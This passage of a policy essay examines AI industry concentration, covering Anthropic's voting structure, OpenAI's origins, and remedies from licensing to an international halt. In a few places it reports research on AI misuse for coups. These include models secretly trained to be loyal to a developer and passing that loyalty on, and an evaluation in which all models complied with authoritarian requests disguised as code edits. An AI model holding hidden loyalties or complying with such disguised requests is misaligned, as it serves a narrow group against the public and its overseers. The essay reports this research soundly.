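A three-month lag on benchmarks may understate the leaders' advantage. PitchBook's point about reliability suggests that a small difference in quality can be worth a lot to a business. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed developers could pull clearly ahead, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers of downloadable models may never see. The estimates also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released. The limit on prices lasts only as long as somebody keeps giving good models away. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so American and Chinese officials both have some influence over whether that continues.

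### Who controls the companies

Market shares say nothing about who makes the decisions inside a company. At Anthropic, seven co-founders and a handful of trustees make most of the important ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which contains its prospectus, describes several classes of share:

- Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, have one vote each but never more than 49.9% of the total.
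- A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
- A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board.
- Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, normally have no vote.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. He says that another holding, of 846.8 million shares, is about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders have half the votes while owning roughly a tenth of the shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and would keep those votes even after doing so.

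Amodei can't outvote everyone alone, whereas Zuckerberg can at Meta. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the public's, and the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still involved. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust is a weaker check than it looks, because the founders can overrule it with the support of employees. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a global health charity, may be wise and independent, but the public didn't choose them either.

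Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Extinction warnings can't be the general cause of these arrangements, though Anthropic justifies its own by its mission of developing AI safely.

Written rules are also an incomplete measure of who has power. OpenAI's non-profit board was formally above Altman and had the legal right to dismiss him, which it did in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days.

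### Wealth, lobbying and governments

Personal wealth is fairly easy to estimate once shares trade publicly. At the IPO price of $83, each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Giving away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion, though donors can gain influence by choosing which causes to support. The political power that money buys is much harder to measure. Campaign spending is a poor guide because a contribution may not change a vote. The leading companies could also spend far more if they wanted to, since Anthropic's $40 million contribution to a political non-profit was less than five hours' revenue at the company's October rate.

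Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a company the means and motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. If so, measures of economic and political power should rise together. Companies' own reports are little help in checking this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged the centralisation of power, though experts rated it among the most severe risks from AI.

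Governments' dependence on a few suppliers is easier to measure, but concentration figures can overstate a supplier's power. When Anthropic was the only AI supplier on the Pentagon's classified networks, that market had a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 10,000, the maximum. Yet the company had little leverage in its dispute with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A better measure would include how many alternative suppliers a government has and how long switching would take.

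### Did the warnings make AI more concentrated?

Extinction warnings can't explain the most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain. ASML was the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines years before AI executives signed the extinction statement, and China already dominated gallium production. The five companies whose share of computing power grew in 2024 and 2025 include Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose best-known leaders have mostly played down the danger.

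The cost of computing is a more obvious barrier to competing at the frontier of AI than anything the warnings have produced so far. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within 12 months. Some of the contracts require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity. A safety law that cost $10 million a year, the example used earlier, would add about 0.014% to that year's bill. A licensing system that caused delays or a badly written antitrust waiver might matter much more than compliance costs, but governments have adopted neither.

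Computing is one of several rival explanations. A company must pay to train a model whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so the largest companies can spread the cost over the most customers. Akimitsu cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who find that data and talent favour large developers in much the same way. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) also describes computing and data as a "moat" around the leading companies. Revenue then lets a successful company buy more computing power and train a better model, which brings in more revenue. These barriers can fall, however. By Du's figures, DeepSeek trained one model for $5.4 million, while OpenAI spent $340 million on another.

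Mitra and colleagues also report the view of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, that both hype and fear-mongering strengthen the companies' claims about their technology. Warnings could plausibly add to concentration in this way, but this is a hypothesis rather than a measurement. Du's figures don't fit it well, because the index for model developers fell by more than half between early 2023 and early 2026, when the warnings became prominent. The index might have fallen further without the warnings, though, so the trend alone can't settle the question.

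A proper test of whether a law increased concentration needs a comparison group. Suppose a safety law covers only the largest models, and the concentration index for those models rises from 2,000 to 2,600. Over the same period, the index for smaller models, whose developers face the same chip prices and salaries, rises from 2,000 to 2,400. The 200-point difference between the two increases would be a reasonable estimate of the law's effect. To attribute that effect to extinction warnings, a critic would also have to show that legislators wouldn't have passed the law without them.

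Coxon's resignation offers a quicker test of whether warnings drive customers and investors towards the leading companies, because those companies didn't choose its timing. Researchers could compare each developer's share of usage and new investment in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026. If warnings have this effect, the largest companies' shares should have risen faster than their earlier trend, and by more in countries where many people saw the post. The researchers would have to allow for new models released around then.

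Nobody appears to have published either test. Akimitsu, Du, and Cen and colleagues measure concentration or the links behind it, but none estimates how much the warnings contributed. Even a careful study might miss a small effect, because the leading companies' revenue more than tripled in eight months for reasons largely unrelated to fear of extinction.

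## When preventing catastrophe and spreading power pull apart

If extinction warnings do make AI more concentrated, someone who believes them might accept that to improve humanity's chance of survival. But many of the people who give the warnings also count concentration of power among the catastrophes they want to prevent. That is difficult because some measures that reduce the risk of disaster increase the concentration of power, and vice versa.

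### Concentration as a catastrophe

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in 2023. That year, three of its researchers described in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* how fear of AI could lead to tyranny (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). A government afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might increase surveillance and reserve the best systems for a "trusted minority". That minority could watch everyone without enlisting millions of officials. The regime might also survive its leader's death, which is often when such regimes fall. Hendrycks and his colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so they see this as more than a side effect of safety policy.

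In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a faster route to concentrated power. Like Amodei, they argue that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal to them personally, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. A developer could also secretly train models to be loyal to it, and an army might later adopt them. Those models might then pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build.

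There is a little evidence on whether today's models would refuse to help with a coup. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes a "Dictatorship Eval" by the Stanford researcher Andy Hall. Some models refused direct authoritarian requests, but all complied when Hall disguised the requests as harmless code edits, so it would be unwise to rely on such refusals. The test doesn't show that a coup would succeed.

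*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds economic routes. The leading companies might file patents on an unprecedented scale, or "use their temporary influence to shape national and international regulation" and so make their lead permanent. Here, people who take extreme risks from AI seriously are describing something close to what critics say the warnings are for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't amount to a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Davidson and his colleagues have at least part of an explanation, because their scenarios remove the people who might have refused an order.

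The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated centralised power nearly as dangerous as weapons. The table gives their average estimates of the chance that each risk causes a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
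| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, so most of these outcomes fall far short of extinction. The estimates are uncertain, and each expert had to imagine what the safeguards would be, but the experts expected safeguards to cut the danger from competition by more than half and the danger from centralisation by only about two-fifths. One of them called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

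### Amodei on companies like his own

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks those he fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control AI companies.

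Few chief executives would write this about their own industry, and it doesn't seem to help Anthropic sell anything. But he puts companies like Anthropic last in the ranking, and the first defence he proposes is to deny chips to China, which would hold back his competitors. He suggests that the companies themselves make public promises, for example not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda, but such promises are a weak check on a company whose seven founders control half the votes.

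Amodei also worries about private fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of the American economy, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had already passed that by January. Amodei thinks AI could create fortunes in the trillions, whose owners might effectively control government policy while other citizens lost the leverage their work gives them. His own shares were worth about a thirtieth of that $600 billion at Anthropic's IPO price, and his power comes much more from running the company than from his wealth.

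### Why OpenAI began

Fear that one company would control advanced AI helped create OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit (court records reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk later said he had imagined an open-source counterweight to Google's power, according to Fortune (2023). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his 2016 complaint about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

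By September 2017, OpenAI's founders also feared one another. In an email that month, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure he proposed could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as the power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

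Testing the intent reading requires evidence like these private messages, which count both for and against the founders. They worried about concentration long before OpenAI had a popular product, but each more readily saw a would-be dictator in someone else than in himself. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can also make Altman's 2015 argument. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Each new company took some power away from the leader and added another competitor to the race.

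In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that firms such as Google and Meta would steer AI towards bad or even catastrophic outcomes, and claimed that they alone could be trusted with it. The same market incentives, they argue, then turned the new companies into "corporate behemoths" that put investors before the public. Sutskever and Brockman's confession about money supports this, and suggests that the change began very early. But the emails show the founders arguing about who would be in charge at least as much as about money, so market incentives are probably only part of the explanation.

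Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to 560 The Answer's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. The verdict did not address whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Michigan Public (2026) points out. Musk said he would appeal.

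### The dilemma

A government can watch a few developers more easily than many, and each additional developer is another chance of misuse or a fatal mistake. But when there are only a few, each holds more power and has fewer others that can check it.

People can agree on all of that and still disagree about how many developers there should be. In an invented example, each developer has a 1% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of trying to seize power. A lone developer's attempt always succeeds, but rivals defeat 90% of attempts if there are three developers and 99% if there are ten. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe, first under these assumptions and then with one of the two dangers reduced.

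| Assumptions | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.9% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Accidents five times rarer (0.2% each) | 10.2% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to seize power ten times rarer (1% each) | 2.0% | 3.3% | 9.7% |

Three developers are safest under the original assumptions. Ten are safest if engineers can make accidents rare, and one is safest if the law can make that developer's owner trustworthy. So the disagreement is largely about which danger people know how to reduce. The calculations are also based on the assumption that the developers' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten use a training method with the same hidden flaw, each additional developer adds less risk than the table shows, but the other developers are also less likely to notice the flaw.

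*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one developer with several in more detail. It tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, because regulators could limit racing between companies, whereas a single project with enormous power could ignore the checks on it. Forethought stresses how uncertain this is, and says no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

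### Would a few developers be easier to oversee?

AI companies are easier to inspect when there are fewer of them. METR needed eleven weeks to study Anthropic's progress, and it couldn't do that at fifty companies. Theft is also easier to prevent with fewer companies, since a thief who wants a powerful model only has to break into the worst-defended company that has one. But Forethought notes that a single project would be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks.

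But having few developers doesn't mean that anybody oversees them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that private companies were developing powerful AI with very little government oversight. There were only a handful of frontier companies when President Trump revoked the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, which had required companies to share the results of safety tests.

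A few companies may also race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that whoever tries to be first will put less effort into reducing risk, and that there are several independent risks. Solving alignment would remove only one of them, because the winner could still misuse an obedient system, perhaps years later. Suppose that racing raises each developer's chance of an accident from 1% to 4% in the invented example. Three racing developers would then have an 11.5% chance of causing at least one accident, compared with 9.6% for ten careful ones. This is a serious objection to any plan that limits the number of developers but lets them race, because such a plan would concentrate power without making the public safer.

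Company leaders tend to describe the AI race as outside their control. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats it as a force of nature "rather than a choice made by leaders like himself". His change of position supports the objection. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI, but by September he was asking his rivals to slow down with him. Competition can also improve safety. Forethought suggests that rivals might scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible, and that customers might pay for safer products if they can identify them.

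Merging AI companies into one project wouldn't necessarily end the race. If the United States did this to beat China, China might speed up its work or merge its own companies, and pausing a project set up to win would be politically hard.

### Would more developers spread power?

Forethought gives good reasons to expect that having several competing AI companies would help spread power. Competitors have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to them. They have the skill and the motive to expose secret loyalties in a rival's systems. A government would also find it harder to merge with several companies than with one.

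However, counting developers exaggerates how widely power is spread. Ten companies that buy their chips from Nvidia and rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft are less independent than they look. And if all ten sell mainly to large businesses, ordinary people may gain little beyond lower prices.

It also exaggerates the danger of misuse, which depends more on how many people can use a capability than on how many companies built it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and fear that AI assistants could multiply that number many times. One careless company with a billion users could cause that increase as easily as twenty small ones. They propose offering dangerous capabilities only through a service that the developer controls, after checking who the customers are. These safeguards depend on the developer's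 control over access, which is also a large part of its power.

The number of developers matters more with open-weight models, because one group can release a model even if all the others judge it too dangerous, and nobody can undo the release. If twenty groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, there is a 64% chance that at least one will release it.

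### Five remedies

People who want to prevent a catastrophe have proposed very different remedies, and so have people who mainly want to take power from technology companies.

| Remedy | Effect on misuse and loss of control | Effect on concentration | Present leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| License a few companies | Reduces both if the regulator is good, but racing may continue | Increases it | Stay in charge |
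| Open models with stronger defences | Depends on the defences, which are weakest in biology | Reduces it among users, less among developers | Stay in charge but can charge less |
| Public ownership | Could end the race at home | Moves power to the state | Lose their companies |
| Data-centre moratorium | Slows growth but leaves existing models running | Favours those who already own computing power | Stay in charge but can't expand as planned |
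| International halt | Reduces the risk of superintelligence most, if governments enforce it | Moves power to governments and inspectors | Lose their main project |

Licensing is the measure that most helps the present leaders, even apart from compliance costs, because it limits who can join them. But a regulator could also attach conditions that address concentration, such as requiring licence holders to serve customers on equal terms and to let outsiders test their models for secret loyalties. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before they release its weights, which would in effect require permission only for dangerous open models.

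The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that keeping it in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would instead strengthen defences at the places where attackers have to act. For example, an email provider can block a phishing message whichever model wrote it, so society doesn't need to control every model.

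Stronger defences work better against some dangers than others. Amodei thinks defenders have a reasonable chance of keeping up with cyberattacks but is much less hopeful about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but desktop machines may let a buyer avoid that screening. Stronger defences also wouldn't help much against an AI that can outwit the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems are close, but anyone who disagrees will find their remedy inadequate.

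Schneier and Sanders would have the American government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. They would split each company in two, with public laboratories developing the models under the supervision of Congress and local or regional utilities running the computing, much as they supply water. The executives and investors would get no generous payout. Investors have since paid record sums for Anthropic's shares, so the condition is far from being met, but a government could nationalise a healthy company too.

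Extinction plays little part in this proposal, since Schneier and Sanders consider the goal of replacing people with AGI "fanciful". The proposal would take power from the executives and give much of it to politicians, and several readers of Schneier's blog objected that they didn't trust the current administration with it. The regional utilities are a good answer to part of that worry, but other plans for state involvement lack them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. It acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. If the four were of equal size, the concentration index would rise from 2,500 to the maximum of 10,000.

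In spring 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and stopped it raising electricity prices. This is the only one of the five remedies that makes redistribution a condition of further growth. Transformer criticises the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective", and for relying on export controls to stop development moving abroad, without any route to a treaty.

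The bill could also help some of the largest technology companies. Existing data centres would become more valuable if nobody could build new ones, which would favour owners such as Google over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. It would therefore be strange for Anthropic to want a moratorium, and in January Amodei wrote that such bans wouldn't address the real concerns.

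Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere. In their book they propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips would need about 400 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the American laws begin to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit so low because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. They would outlaw the publication of research that makes AI more powerful. They think governments must be ready, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre in a country that refuses to comply.

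A halt on these terms needs emergency powers of the kind Thiel fears, and inspectors with broad authority over science. It would do almost nothing for the technology leaders critics usually accuse. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer build the systems that justify much of their spending and their share prices. If the treaty let them keep selling existing models, they would be protected from competition by better ones, but investors have paid for far more than that. Some on the left reach a similar position because they distrust the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future.

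### Who would still be in charge?

The accusation is most convincing when the proposed remedy leaves the present leaders in charge, as licensing and voluntary pacing do. Both let the people who describe the danger keep their companies and face fewer new rivals. The accusation is least convincing when the remedy is a halt or public ownership, because Altman and Amodei would lose most of what they are accused of protecting. Stronger antitrust enforcement would also reduce their power, though it might leave more companies racing.

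But campaigners don't choose which remedy their warnings lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares may persuade voters that superintelligence would kill everyone, and those voters may then accept a licensing law because it is the only measure on offer. The remedies that would hurt the leaders most are also the hardest to enact. In the spring, Transformer gave the moratorium bill "virtually zero chance" of becoming law. The Democrats have since won Congress, but President Trump can still veto what they pass, and an international halt would also need China's agreement. The leading companies could therefore gain from fears spread by people who want to shut them down.
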